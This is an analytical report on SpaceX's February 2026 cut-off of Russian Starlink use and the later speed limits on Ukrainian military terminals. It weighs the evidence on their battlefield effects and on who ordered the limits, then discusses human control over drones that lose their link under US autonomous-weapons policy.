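The least suspect measurements come from internet companies that took no part in the war. Doug Madory, head of internet analysis at the network-monitoring company Kentik, found that Starlink traffic in Ukraine fell by 75 per cent, according to dev.ua's *Starlink traffic in Ukraine dropped by 75% after terminal verification*. Figures from Cloudflare, which carries much of the world's web traffic, show a sharp drop on 4 February. Militarnyi's *In Ukraine, Starlink Data Traffic Drops 75% After Russian Army Disconnection* reports that traffic then averaged about 25 to 30 per cent of its earlier level and did not recover.

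The traffic figures are good evidence of when SpaceX acted and that the change was very large. They are much weaker evidence of how much of the network Russia had been using, and they do not show that Russian forces had generated three quarters of the traffic. Ukraine had about 200,000 terminals, and its army used Starlink more widely than Russia's did. Unregistered Ukrainian terminals also lost service, although many should have returned within days, producing a partial recovery in the figures. The whitelist may also have changed how the monitoring companies recognised Ukrainian traffic, for example if approved terminals received new internet addresses.

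Fedorov gave a more specific figure, saying that the number of Russian video streams from the front had fallen to one eleventh of its previous level. The figure probably comes from Ukrainian interception, and Fedorov, who had requested the block, had an interest in its success. Andriy Biletsky, a Ukrainian corps commander, estimated that Russian strikes had become 20 to 40 per cent less effective.

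The two figures are compatible. Many Russian FPV drones near the front use radio or trail a fibre-optic cable, so their pilots could still see and steer. Those who lost video were mostly commanders and artillery crews further back. Mustang saw the same effect from the other side of the line. He said Russian artillery and mortar fire "dropped drastically" on the day of the shutdown, and FPV attacks fell too.

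### Strikes on supply roads

The E-50 campaign depended much more directly on the satellite link, because most of the highway was beyond the range of an ordinary Molniya and of direct radio.

Rubikon's videos are a crude record of its strikes before and after the cut-off. Until the end of January, the unit published videos of strikes deep behind the front, on roads that analysts could identify. It posted no such videos in the first weeks of February, according to The Insider. The Institute for the Study of War found that Rubikon kept posting strikes after 4 February but no longer said where they took place. Ukrainian soldiers also told The Insider that the Molniya drones that had been attacking supply vehicles in the Dnipropetrovsk region had disappeared.

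Rubikon publishes videos to advertise its successes, so it may have exaggerated the campaign in January and may have had other reasons for leaving out locations in February. The Ukrainian soldiers had an interest too, though they would have endangered their own drivers by pretending that a road was safe. A count of vehicles hit on the E-50 each day would be much better evidence, but neither army has published one.

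### Assaults and territory

Early Ukrainian accounts of the effect on the ground war varied. On 5 February, Beskrestnov wrote that Russian command had collapsed and that assaults had stopped in many areas. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026) reports that a source in Ukraine's General Staff was more careful, telling Interfax-Ukraine that there were fewer attacks in some areas. Valentyn Prokopchenko of the 13th Khartia Brigade told Euromaidan Press that Russian actions had become less coordinated, but that there was "nothing substantial as of now".

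The General Staff's own figures fit Prokopchenko's view better. They show 338 combat engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day from the 2nd to the 8th. The average for January and February was about 180 a day, so the 1st was exceptionally violent and the following week was close to normal. The number also fell two days before Russian terminals stopped working. The figures are therefore little evidence that the cut-off reduced the number of assaults along the whole front, though it may have made them less effective.

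Russian advances slowed. The table shows how much ground Russian forces took each week, according to DeepState, a Ukrainian mapping project cited in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Moscow’s territorial gains falter as world marks fourth anniversary of Russia’s invasion* (2026), and the Institute for the Study of War, cited in NV's *Ukraine pushes Russian forces back, no defense collapse on front predicted*. The two sets of figures cover slightly different weeks.

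| Week in 2026 | DeepState, km² | Institute for the Study of War, km² |
|---|---|---|
| End of January | 90 | 141 |
| First week of February | 53 | – |
| Second week of February | 28 | 74 |
| 16–22 February | 21 | – |

Both series fall by roughly half or more, but weekly gains had already varied widely since late November. DeepState also recorded a Russian gain of only 14 km² in one week of March 2025, when Russian troops still had Starlink.

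Ukraine meanwhile regained 201 km² between 11 and 15 February, mainly east of the city of Zaporizhzhia, according to the news agency AFP's calculations from the institute's maps. This was its fastest advance since the summer of 2023. BSS's *Ukraine made fastest battlefield gain in 2.5 years last week* (2026) reports that, according to Kyiv and independent analysts, Russia had controlled 72 km² of this land and had only claimed the other 129 km². Nearly two thirds of the gain may therefore have involved driving out scattered Russian groups, or correcting a map, more than breaking through a defended line.

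Other totals range from 49 km², a conservative estimate cited by The Insider for two sectors, to the 400 km² that Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, claimed for the period since the end of January. Syrskyi had an interest in reporting a high number. Some Ukrainian soldiers were skeptical. One from the Aidar battalion told Gwara Media, a Ukrainian outlet, that he laughed at news that villages near Dobropillia had been liberated, because Ukraine had already held them for two months.

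### How Russia adapted

Russia's deputy defence minister, Alexei Krivoruchko, said that losing the terminals had not affected the drone forces. Pro-war Russian bloggers dismissed this, and their complaints are more persuasive because they went against their own side's interest. The Moscow Times' *Pro-War Bloggers Report Starlink Outage on Ukrainian Front Line* (2026) counted at least nine who confirmed the outage. In a radio intercept that Ukrainian eavesdroppers played for Naber, a soldier said that his unit had only "radios, cables and pigeons" left, though the eavesdroppers chose which recordings to play.

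For several days, Russian units relied mainly on older equipment. They then laid more fibre-optic cable and field telephone lines, and set up chains of Wi-Fi antennas. These took longer to install than a Starlink dish, and Ukrainian drones attacked both the equipment and the soldiers who maintained it. Russia's own satellite service, run by Gazprom Space Systems, was a poor substitute. Euromaidan Press' *It's ass* (2026) reports that the service has only five geostationary satellites and that Russian civilian customers use most of their capacity. Soldiers complained that wind or snow could knock its large dishes out of alignment, and Ukrainian observers began to recognise command posts by these dishes.

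Some of the effect wore off quickly. By mid-February, according to Naber, Russian shelling had increased again, though mostly against positions that Russian gunners had mapped long before. They could apparently still fire at known coordinates but found it harder to find and hit new targets. A Ukrainian military spokesman said on 17 February that Russian forces in the Zaporizhzhia sector were using fewer FPV drones and more glide bombs, which need no steering by an operator after release.

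Long-range strikes on moving vehicles were harder to replace. Russia continued to control some Shahed drones through mesh networks, but these need many drones in the air at once to carry the signal. A Ukrainian drone commander expected Russia to need about six months to find an alternative to Starlink. Russia's long-term plan is Rassvet, its own low-orbit satellite network. *Russia is building Starlink no foreign company can switch off* (Katola, 2026) described Rassvet as still under construction in late October 2026.

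### How much the cut-off explains

Several other things changed in the same weeks. On 10 February, Russia's internet regulator began slowing Telegram, the messaging app that many Russian units used to share coordinates, drone footage and air-defence warnings. Kolomychenko reports that the authorities later agreed to postpone the slowdown in the war zone, so its effect at the front is unclear. But Ukraine made its fastest gains in the five days after the slowdown began, and crediting all of those gains to the Starlink cut-off assumes that the Telegram slowdown made no difference.

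Ukraine had also moved large forces to the south before the advance. Preparing an offensive takes longer than the day SpaceX may have needed to write its software, so Ukraine had probably already been planning an attack there. The cut-off may have helped the attack succeed or determined when it began. Ukraine was also increasingly attacking Rubikon's drone crews, which could account for part of the fall in strikes on roads.

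The timing of the cut-off was not random either. Fedorov asked for help because Russian drone strikes had become unusually damaging, and better weeks tend to follow unusually bad ones even when nobody intervenes.

These objections seriously weaken the evidence from the territory figures, but they weaken the evidence from the highway strikes much less. Rubikon's videos of deep strikes stopped before Russia slowed Telegram, and Ukrainian troop movements in the south would not have stopped drones from flying over the E-50. The cause is also easy to identify, because strikes on moving trucks depended on live video. Within six days of Fedorov announcing his request, SpaceX had disconnected the terminals, and the evidence strongly suggests that Russia's Starlink-controlled strikes on supply roads had largely ended.

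SpaceX could not stop Russian drones that used other links. On 1 February, with the speed cap already in force, four Shaheds hit a bus carrying miners near Ternivka and killed at least 12 people. According to Beskrestnov, the drones' operators controlled them through a mesh network.

The cut-off also alarmed some people on the Ukrainian side. James, an American engineer who runs a fibre-optics laboratory for an Azov battalion, told Euromaidan Press that Musk "could just as easily switch off Ukraine's command and control". Ukraine nevertheless became more dependent on the network over the following months. *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) describes how Ukrainian forces steadily expanded their own satellite-controlled strikes from the spring of 2026.

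## The speed limits on Ukrainian military terminals in late 2026

On the night of 13 to 14 October 2026, terminals on fast-moving Ukrainian drones and vehicles started to lose their satellite connection. The terminals used Starshield, the service SpaceX sells to armed forces, though Ukrainian officials later said the limits affected ordinary Starlink too. Nobody had warned Ukraine. Its officials asked SpaceX, the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon who had decided to limit the terminals, and got contradictory answers.

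### From the first dropouts to December

In the first hours, the limit differed from unit to unit. Stanciuc, citing Politico Europe, gives a range of 72 to 161 km/h, and some units reported losing the link at about 60 km/h. On 14 October, Ukraine's defence ministry said that terminals now stayed connected at up to 160 km/h but that the speed limit remained. A ministry source said the next day that terminals worked in motion again, according to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*.

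On 16 October Denys Sienik, Ukraine's chargé d'affaires in Washington, told an American television channel that Starshield was still unstable. Kyiv was waiting for the Pentagon and SpaceX to confirm that they had fully restored it (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Ukraine awaits Pentagon, SpaceX confirmation that Starshield is fully restored*, 2026). The same day, the Ukrainian military drove cars with terminals through European Union countries at 180 km/h, and the connection held, but it cut out at 161 km/h once the cars crossed into Ukraine (Ravid, *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system still restricted in Ukraine*, 2026). Ukrainian officials said that before October the network had worked even on drones flying at 400 km/h.

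Trump then said all the restrictions were gone, but Serhiy Sternenko, an activist and former adviser to the defence ministry, reported on 23 October that the links were still unstable (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Starlink and Starshield remain unstable in Ukraine despite Trump’s claim* (2026)). Full speed came back the next day. Defence Minister Yevhenii Khmara said the ministry's monitoring showed stable connections above 250 mph, or about 400 km/h (CBS News' *Ukraine says it regained full use of Starlink* (2026)).

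The good service lasted 17 days. According to Ravid (2026), in *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again*, a Ukrainian official said on 12 November that the restrictions had been back for three days, which dates their return to 10 November. Sienik said that the link shut down when drones flew faster than 100 mph (161 km/h), the same figure as in October. Two soldiers told Cook in mid-November that the limits were still in place, and Zelensky told Bloomberg the same on 24 November. By the start of December, neither Ukraine nor SpaceX appears to have announced a return to full speed.

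### Cancelled flights and missed interceptions

The limits affected crews most on the first day. Beskrestnov, by then a presidential adviser, said that the lack of warning had disrupted several missions (The Straits Times, *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military*, 2026). Commanders also reported losing drones (Kullab, *What to know about Starshield and why its disruption rattled Ukraine’s forces*, 2026). A commander whose unit flies Hornets told Politico that the limit was "comparable to a nuclear strike against us" and that all operations were on hold.

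That officer was describing the period when some terminals failed at the speed of a car. The 7th Air Assault Corps also cancelled missions and had dropouts of 10 to 20 seconds in that period, when its drones were losing the link at only 110 to 120 km/h. After the threshold rose to 160 km/h, a drone cruising at those speeds should have kept its connection. Some launches probably remained difficult, because mid-range drones need to fly relatively fast during take-off. Andrii Biletskyi, whose Third Army Corps led a Ukrainian advance around Lyman that summer, told Ukrainian media that the changes had affected military operations only briefly and had hurt civilians more.

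Civilians suffered because the limit weakened air defence. Russia's jet-powered attack drones fly at about 400 km/h, and one model, the Geran-5, can reach 600 km/h, according to Katola (2026), in *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three*. An interceptor limited to 160 km/h cannot catch either from behind. It can still hit one that is coming towards it, provided it starts close enough to the target's path. Suppose the interceptor flies at speed v and the target flies straight at a higher speed V. The interceptor can reach it only if the angle θ between the target's heading and the line from the target to the interceptor satisfies

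sin θ ≤ v / V.

With the interceptor's speed v at 160 km/h and the target's speed V at 400 km/h, θ can be at most about 24 degrees, or about 15 degrees against a Geran-5 at full speed. An interceptor that matched its target's speed could start from almost anywhere ahead of it, out to nearly 90 degrees. These figures assume perfect steering and unlimited range, so the limits are narrower in practice. Each crew can therefore protect a much narrower strip of ground, and Ukraine would need many more crews to cover the same cities.

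In November, Zelensky said that Russian jet drones were hitting electrical substations because of the speed limits. He may be right, but Russia was also launching far more of them. Ukraine's prime minister, Serhii Koretskyi, said Russia was on track to launch up to 6,500 that month, twelve times as many as in August. That increase would have led to more hits on substations even if every interceptor had flown at full speed.

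Ukraine could separate the two causes by comparing the share of jet drones it shot down during the ten days of limits in October, the 17 days of full speed, and the weeks after 10 November. It does not appear to have published those figures. The Institute for the Study of War expected the limits to put "significantly more strain" on fighter jets and shoulder-fired missiles, which are scarcer than drones.

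The official who spoke to Ravid said that the restrictions had affected 10 per cent of missions on the first day and 50 per cent on the second, and that by the third day "100% of the missions fail". The official did not define a mission. Every interceptor that has to exceed 161 km/h would fail, but a slow reconnaissance drone should not. A few days later, a soldier near Kupiansk told Cook that the limits slowed his unit down and made it lose valuable time, which suggests that some missions still worked. The 100 per cent figure probably covers only flights that needed to go faster than the limit.

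Democratic US senators Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons used weaker numbers in a letter published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026). They wrote that Russia launched nearly 4,000 aerial attacks during the October restrictions. The newspaper report they cite counted 1,600 bombs and 2,300 drones in one week. Interceptor drones are of little use against falling bombs, so the speed limit can hardly have mattered for the bombs, which made up about two fifths of those attacks.

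### Contradictory answers

Ukrainian officials called senior officials at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon on 14 and 15 October. According to The Straits Times, a senior Ukrainian official told Reuters that the US officials had replied that the White House decided on the limits. Two days later, another Ukrainian official told Ravid that SpaceX had officially cited a technical problem, while Ukraine's contacts inside the company blamed the White House and the White House blamed Musk.

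The table below lists statements by American officials, SpaceX and Musk. The 14 October statements come from The Record, Pete Hegseth's and Marco Rubio's come from the senators' letter, and Musk's later statement comes from *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning* (Zoria, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 14 October | Musk | The US military, and ultimately the president, decide any limits on Starshield |
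| 14 October | Trump administration officials | The government does not control SpaceX and did not order the limits |
| 15 October | A senior US official | The president never made such a request |
| 16 October | Trump | The White House was not involved |
| By 17 October | SpaceX, according to a Ukrainian official | A technical problem |
| About 20 October | Defense Secretary Hegseth | SpaceX could impose limits by itself under its terms of service |
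| About 21 October | Secretary of State Rubio | Decisions about Starlink access rest with SpaceX |
| 24 October | Musk | SpaceX "simply enforced" its terms |
| 12 November | SpaceX | "There has been no change" |
| 13 November | SpaceX, according to Zelensky | No restrictions, only a technical issue |

Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that Moscow had no official information about the restrictions and would prefer that nobody used Starlink for military purposes in the war.

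Ukraine therefore could not learn who had refused it the connection. After the Sevastopol raid in 2022, Musk told Fedorov that he would not turn on coverage, so Fedorov knew whom he had to persuade. In October 2026 Fedorov, no longer defence minister, again appealed for full speed, and Musk told him that the decision was the US government's. Administration officials denied this. Ukraine could not offer a concession, correct a misunderstanding or challenge a breach of contract without knowing who had acted and why.

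Ravid writes that Ukraine gets Starshield through an agreement with the US government, while Germany reportedly pays for it. If both are true, Ukraine may have no contract of its own with SpaceX, and so no right to demand an explanation from the company.

Ukraine also had trouble finding out what the limit was. The army learned where it applied by driving cars across a border, and learned from its own monitoring when the limit had ended. With notice of the speed, area and starting time, a commander could have changed the flight plans that evening.

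### SpaceX's terms as an explanation

On 24 October, Musk said that Ukrainian troops had used the civilian network for drone strikes, in breach of Starlink's terms, and that SpaceX had closed this "loophole". Ukrainian officials disputed this (Associated Press' *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms* (2026)), and a presidential adviser called Musk's remarks "very strange".

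The explanation could be true. SpaceX's standard terms would let it disconnect an ordinary Starlink terminal on a strike drone, and the February cut-off shows that it will impose an indiscriminate speed cap before it has sorted its users. It might have done the same in October, limiting all fast-moving terminals in Ukraine for ten days while it separated military accounts from civilian ones.

But no Ukrainian official has described any such sorting. Ukraine reported that Starshield terminals were losing their connection, even though Musk had said in March that military users should be on Starshield. The cap also affected interceptors, although Musk had written that Starlink was for civilian or defensive activities. A company that wanted to keep civilian terminals off strike drones had no reason to slow a military terminal on a drone defending a power station.

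Musk's two statements can be partly reconciled. On 14 October he was writing about Starshield, which he said the government controls, and on 24 October about Starlink, which SpaceX controls. Ukraine said both networks had slowed. Perhaps SpaceX limited one of them under its terms while the government limited the other. That would not explain why both limits would have started on the same night.

Musk's explanation fits the events of November least well. SpaceX said that nothing had changed. If it had been enforcing its terms again, it could have said so, as Musk had done less than three weeks earlier.

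### A technical fault

Zelensky thought the road test ruled out a technical fault. He said the limits applied inside Ukraine but not in the EU, so "this is a planned operation". The test shows that the terminals were working and that the network was applying a map-based rule, but it does not show that anyone meant to apply that rule to Ukraine's army in October.

SpaceX's February speed cap was already such a rule, and special accounts exempted some Ukrainian terminals from it. If SpaceX's software stopped applying those exemptions on the night of 13 October, military terminals would have slowed down in Ukraine and worked normally in Poland, as the cars did. The lowest cut-offs that Ukrainian units reported, about 60 to 72 km/h, are also not far from the February cap of 75 to 90 km/h. The brief dropouts well below the supposed limit look more like a malfunction than a policy.

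The repair is harder to explain if the cause was an accident. Within a day or so, terminals worked reliably enough up to 160 km/h (100 mph), but they did not improve further for more than a week. An engineer fixing an accident would have had no reason to stop at that speed. It is the limit on SpaceX's ordinary mobile plans, which suggests somebody had chosen an existing setting or left it in place. SpaceX had reportedly written the whole February whitelist in about a day, so ten days is a long time to restore a list of exempt accounts.

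If a fault caused the limits, it would have had to recur in November with the same threshold. The rise from 10 to 50 to 100 per cent over three days could come from an error spreading through the network, but engineers also often introduce deliberate changes in stages. SpaceX's statement that it made no change is compatible with a fault, because it may mean only that the company had not altered its policy. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Reports Starshield Limits; SpaceX Tells Axios It Made No Change* (2026) reports that Zelensky, citing a military review of the disruptions, called them "systematic speed restrictions" and said they were not random errors.

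It seems most likely that somebody introduced a limit in a hurry on the first night, that it worked badly, and that SpaceX then corrected the errors but kept the limit.

### The reported order from the White House

Reuters has the most specific evidence about who ordered the October limits. Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that Defense Department leaders had received a message that Starshield for the Ukrainian military needed to be slowed, and that the order came from inside the White House. They did not say who in the White House made the decision or who carried it out. All three were anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether they had seen the message or had heard about it from the same colleague.

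The account has some outside support, because Ukraine's contacts inside SpaceX and whoever answered Kyiv's calls on 14 and 15 October also blamed the White House. Pentagon officials and SpaceX employees would both have preferred the White House to take the blame, but people in at least two organisations gave the same answer in the same week.

In Washington's first denial, a senior official told Reuters only that the president had made no such request. The White House did not respond when Reuters asked whether another official had. The next day, Trump denied that anyone in the White House had made the request. A White House official repeated his denial and added that the service was "currently operational". At the time, Ukrainian interceptors still lost their link if they flew faster than 161 km/h.

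The Telegraph reported on 16 October that Musk had suggested the slowdown to Trump. A source familiar with the discussion told Ravid that Trump "didn't push back", and a senior source told the Telegraph that the two men "were both in it". The White House called the Telegraph's account totally false. If the account is right, it would explain why so many seemingly conflicting statements could each be defended. Musk could say the government had decided, because an official had passed the message to the Pentagon. The senior official could say the president had requested nothing, because Trump had only failed to object to someone else's idea.

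Around the time of his first post, Musk separately suggested that it was "time for Zelensky to go". Trump had also called for elections in Ukraine and for Zelensky's removal.

White House involvement, possibly at Musk's instigation, is the best-supported explanation for the October cap. The evidence for its involvement in November is much weaker. Ukrainian officials told the Financial Times that the United States may have limited the terminals to put pressure on Kyiv during talks with Russia in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November (NV). Ravid reports that Zelensky said the restrictions began shortly before Trump's envoys met Putin at the Kremlin on 12 November. Both accounts rest on timing, and American envoys met one side or the other so often that autumn that a fault on almost any date would have fallen close to a meeting. No American official has described an order for the November cap, even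 anonymously.

### Refineries beyond the network's reach

Trump wanted Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries because he blamed the attacks for high fuel prices before the midterm elections. At a meeting in Miami on 9 October, his son-in-law Jared Kushner and his envoy Steve Witkoff told Ukrainian officials that Washington was frustrated with the strikes. American officials also privately threatened to stop sharing intelligence about Russian missile launches.

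The speed limit could not stop an attack on a refinery, because the drones that fly into Russia do not use Starlink. It would have been a very poor way to protect refineries, which counts against the idea that it was a veto on particular strikes.

It counts much less against the idea that the limit was a punishment or a threat, because someone who wants to force a concession can withhold anything the other side needs. Ukraine said that for several days in October it stopped receiving vital intelligence about incoming ballistic missiles, which also has no direct connection with refineries. The United States denied this. If both reports are true, Ukraine lost two unrelated kinds of American help in the same month, which is easier to explain as pressure than as a fault in a satellite network.

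If the speed limit was meant to pressure Ukraine into ending its strikes on refineries, it did not work. Trump had declared an "energy ceasefire" earlier in October, and observers recorded no Ukrainian refinery strikes for several days, though Moscow disputes this. The limit began during this apparent lull, and Ukraine resumed its attacks the next day, 15 October. Full speed returned nine days later without any announced Ukrainian concession. Zelensky credited public attention for the change. The limit was reimposed in November, after the elections, so fuel prices before the vote cannot explain the second limit.

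American officials had reportedly used Starlink as a threat before. In February 2025, Reuters reported, citing three sources, that US negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access if Kyiv did not agree to a deal over its critical minerals. Musk said the report was false. The United States briefly suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine that March, but Starlink kept working, and the two countries signed a minerals agreement at the end of April.

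The 2025 report makes a White House order in 2026 somewhat more plausible, because it suggests that officials already saw the network as something to bargain with. But like the evidence for that order, the report relies on anonymous sources describing a private conversation, and Musk denied it.

After the 2025 dispute, Musk pledged that Starlink would never turn off Ukraine's terminals. The October limit arguably kept that promise literally, since a terminal on a roof in Kyiv or on a parked truck stayed connected. But for a pilot chasing a drone at 400 km/h, it had the same effect as turning the terminal off.

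### Congress asks for the records

Within two days, members of Congress began asking who was responsible. On 15 October nine senators, five Democrats and four Republicans, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate whether US officials had approved the disruptions or known about them in advance (Anadolu Agency's *US senators seek Pentagon watchdog probe into reported Starshield disruptions in Ukraine* (2026)). They were also worried about American diplomats and soldiers in Kyiv who had struggled to reach shelters during air raids. It is unclear how a speed limit on terminals would have caused that. A lack of missile warnings seems a more likely cause.

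Four days later DeLauro and McCollum (2026), the senior Democrats on the House committee and subcommittee that fund the Pentagon, gave Hegseth thirty days to report who had authorised the restrictions and under what authority. Around the same time, four senators asked SpaceX for its records (EconoTimes' *U.S. Senators Seek SpaceX Records on Reported Ukraine Satellite Limits* (2026)).

Senator Richard Blumenthal, the senior Democrat on the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, opened an inquiry on 22 October. EconoTimes' *Blumenthal Opens Inquiry Into Ukraine’s Starshield Access Limits* (2026) reports that he wanted written answers from Hegseth by 5 November and a briefing from SpaceX by 12 November. He also asked what the Pentagon itself would use if Starshield became unavailable. Because Republicans controlled the Senate, he could request information but could not subpoena it.

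In a letter to the White House that the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published on 23 October, three House Democrats from the Silicon Valley area wrote that either a private contractor had made life-and-death decisions about national security by itself or the president had restricted an ally's military communications. The Telegraph's account suggests a third possibility, that Musk and the White House acted together. The three members asked for a first briefing within 14 days and promised to examine federal money for Musk's companies, including more than $700 million for rural broadband.

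These requests had produced few public answers by mid-November. On 12 November, the day Blumenthal had set for SpaceX's briefing, Zelensky announced that the limits were back. *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine’s Starshield links* (Zoria, 2026) reports that nobody in Washington would say who had ordered the October cap. On 13 November, Shaheen and Coons wrote to Musk that SpaceX had still not explained who authorised the restrictions, what contract allowed them, or whether the company could impose or reverse them on its own.

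In their letter, they told SpaceX to preserve network logs, configuration changes and the names of the people who authorised or made them, going back to 1 September. They also asked it to keep messages with Trump, White House staff and the Pentagon, including those on personal phones and encrypted apps. These records would settle most of the dispute. A log entry for the night of 13 October would show whether an engineer added a limit, removed an exemption or did neither, and the messages might show who had asked for any change.

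The senators wanted written confirmation and answers by 30 November. SpaceX does not appear to have published a reply. As members of the minority party, Shaheen and Coons had no more power than Blumenthal to force one.

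## What happens to human control when the link is refused

The logs that the senators requested would show who limited Ukraine's terminals, but not what the drones did afterwards. A drone's response to losing its link depends on the onboard fallback that its maker or crew set before launch. A crew that expects to lose the link may not launch at all.

### Four possible outcomes

When the link is refused, crews sometimes cancel the mission before launch, so a person makes the decision not to attack. NV's *Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h* (2026) reports that crews under the 7th Air Assault Corps cancelled flights near Huliaipole in southern Ukraine in October 2026.

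A drone that is already in the air may abort, for example by turning back or landing. Nobody has approved a strike and none takes place. The crew made its last decision before take-off, when it set that fallback, but SpaceX, or whoever instructed the company, chose when it took effect.

The drone may instead fly on to a point a person chose earlier. If SpaceX cuts the link 20 minutes into the hypothetical 45-minute flight to a fuel depot, the drone still has 25 minutes to fly. The operator picked the depot before take-off, perhaps from a picture that showed only storage tanks. A bus may have parked beside the tanks since then, but nobody can call off the attack.

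Or the drone may select and attack a target by itself. The crew chooses an area and a kind of target, such as fuel trucks on a certain road, but nobody looks at the particular truck before the drone hits it. The Hornet's software can already do this, according to the Azov officer who spoke to Altman.

| Outcome | Last human decision | When | What the person knew about the target |
|---|---|---|---|
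| The crew cancels the flight | Not to launch | Before take-off | No strike takes place |
| The drone aborts | To make aborting the fallback | Before take-off | No strike takes place |
| The drone flies on to a chosen point | Which place to attack | Minutes or hours before impact | How the place looked earlier |
| The drone selects its own target | Which area and kind of target to allow | Usually before take-off | Nothing about the particular vehicle or building |

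Human control depends more on how recently the operator made the decision than on whether the link works at the moment of impact. If the link fails during a Hornet's final dive, which the drone can complete without help, the decision is only seconds old, and little can have changed on the ground. If the link is cut in the middle of the flight, the decision may be half an hour old.

Links can also fail briefly, as in October, when Ukrainian pilots had interruptions of 10 to 20 seconds. An article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, proposes a rule for such cases: "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." A drone would lose permissions as soon as its information got worse, and would need good evidence to regain them. Without such a rule, a drone might resume its attack as soon as any video returned, before the operator had worked out what was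 in front of it. The rule is also hard to reconcile with a drone that chooses its own targets once the link fails, since that drone gains autonomy when its crew has the least information.

### The comparison with nuclear predelegation

Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. Under predelegation, leaders authorise commanders in advance to use these weapons if communication fails. In the late 1950s, President Dwight Eisenhower gave some American commanders permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack left them unable to contact him. British prime ministers write sealed letters that tell the captains of missile submarines what to do if an attack destroys the government.

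A drone that attacks after losing its link acts on permission that a person gave earlier, as do forces authorized in advance to retaliate if the president is killed. In both cases, cutting communications does not prevent the attack. A company that disconnects such a drone may only stop its operator from calling off the strike. A provider that knew this would have a reason to leave the link on, but armies seldom publish what their drones do when the link is lost, so the provider would usually have to guess.

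The comparison is weakest on who receives the authority. Eisenhower gave it to generals, who could look for signs that the government had survived, weigh the situation and decide not to fire. A drone flying to stored coordinates has nobody on board to reconsider. It is closer to a cruise missile, and armies have used cruise missiles for decades without calling this predelegation. When the drone selects its own target, software makes an important choice after contact ends, as the captain does on a submarine.

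The reason for losing contact is also different. Leaders plan nuclear predelegation for a war in which they are dead or cut off. A drone crew that loses Starlink is usually still alive, and may soon learn that the provider or a government objects to what it is doing. A submarine captain can investigate a loss of contact, but a drone may be unable to tell whether the cause is a refusal, jamming or a broken antenna. If an army sets its drones to keep attacking when they are jammed, they may therefore also keep attacking when the link is refused.

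No commander has ever used predelegated nuclear authority, but armies may lose links to drones every day. If someone finds out what the drones hit, armies can learn from mistakes that they could never risk making with nuclear weapons.

### The American rule on lost communications

The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, included a rule on lost links. The rule applied to semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected, and designers had to make sure that "degraded or lost communications" would not lead them to select and attack new ones. A weapon could still continue to a target that an operator had already selected.

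That sentence is missing from the current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), but the new definitions have much the same effect. A weapon is exempt from senior review as semi-autonomous only if it has no mode in which it is meant to choose targets itself. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, writes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that this wording is new and makes clear that any weapon with an autonomous mode needs review. A drone that starts to choose targets after losing its link has such a mode, so three senior officials would have to approve it before development, and three again before the armed forces could field it.

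A crew could not get around this by telling the drone before launch to attack a certain type of vehicle. Under the directive, an operator has to have chosen the particular tanks to be attacked. The operator can select a specific formation of tanks, but not a model of tank, which is only a general class.

The directive also requires an autonomous weapon to finish its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input". A drone without a link cannot ask its operator, so it would have to stop. But an approved drone that loses its link may continue if it can still stay within those limits.

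*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) treats the idea that American policy requires a human in the loop as a myth. The Pentagon's directive instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the Pentagon has never explained what level is appropriate or who decides, and that the deputy secretary of defense can waive the directive's senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. It also cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review.

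Interceptors are a harder case. The directive exempts some defensive weapons from senior review, including autonomous systems that protect a staffed base from a mass attack by drones or missiles. The exemption applies only if the targets are equipment and the system is designed to let an operator step in and end the attack. If an interceptor loses its link and keeps seeking targets, its operator can no longer step in. It is unclear whether the interceptor still qualifies, because the definition depends on how the system was designed, not on whether the link is working.

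The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum requiring the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. One aim, quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week after the signing, Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would protect troops and allies if a revision shortened testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force.

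The 90 days ended on 3 September. That week, the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI mandate* noted that Trump had also told the Pentagon to preserve the chain of command. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) had listed the January 2023 version as the latest, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer one by early December. A revision could restore the explicit sentence about lost communications, or make it easier to field drones that continue on their own after losing contact.

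Either way, the directive binds only the Pentagon. It does not cover the CIA, as Human Rights Watch points out, and it does not govern how a Ukrainian brigade uses a Hornet bought from an American company.

### Ukraine's practice

Ukraine has no directive like the United States' on human control of weapons and relies on practice instead. In *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, 2025), Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, found that Ukraine had no definition of an autonomous weapon in law or policy. Officials and manufacturers told her that people made the decisions to attack and could override a drone's automatic functions. They wanted to automate as many of the earlier steps as possible, from gathering intelligence to tracking a target, and to limit human input to the decision to attack.

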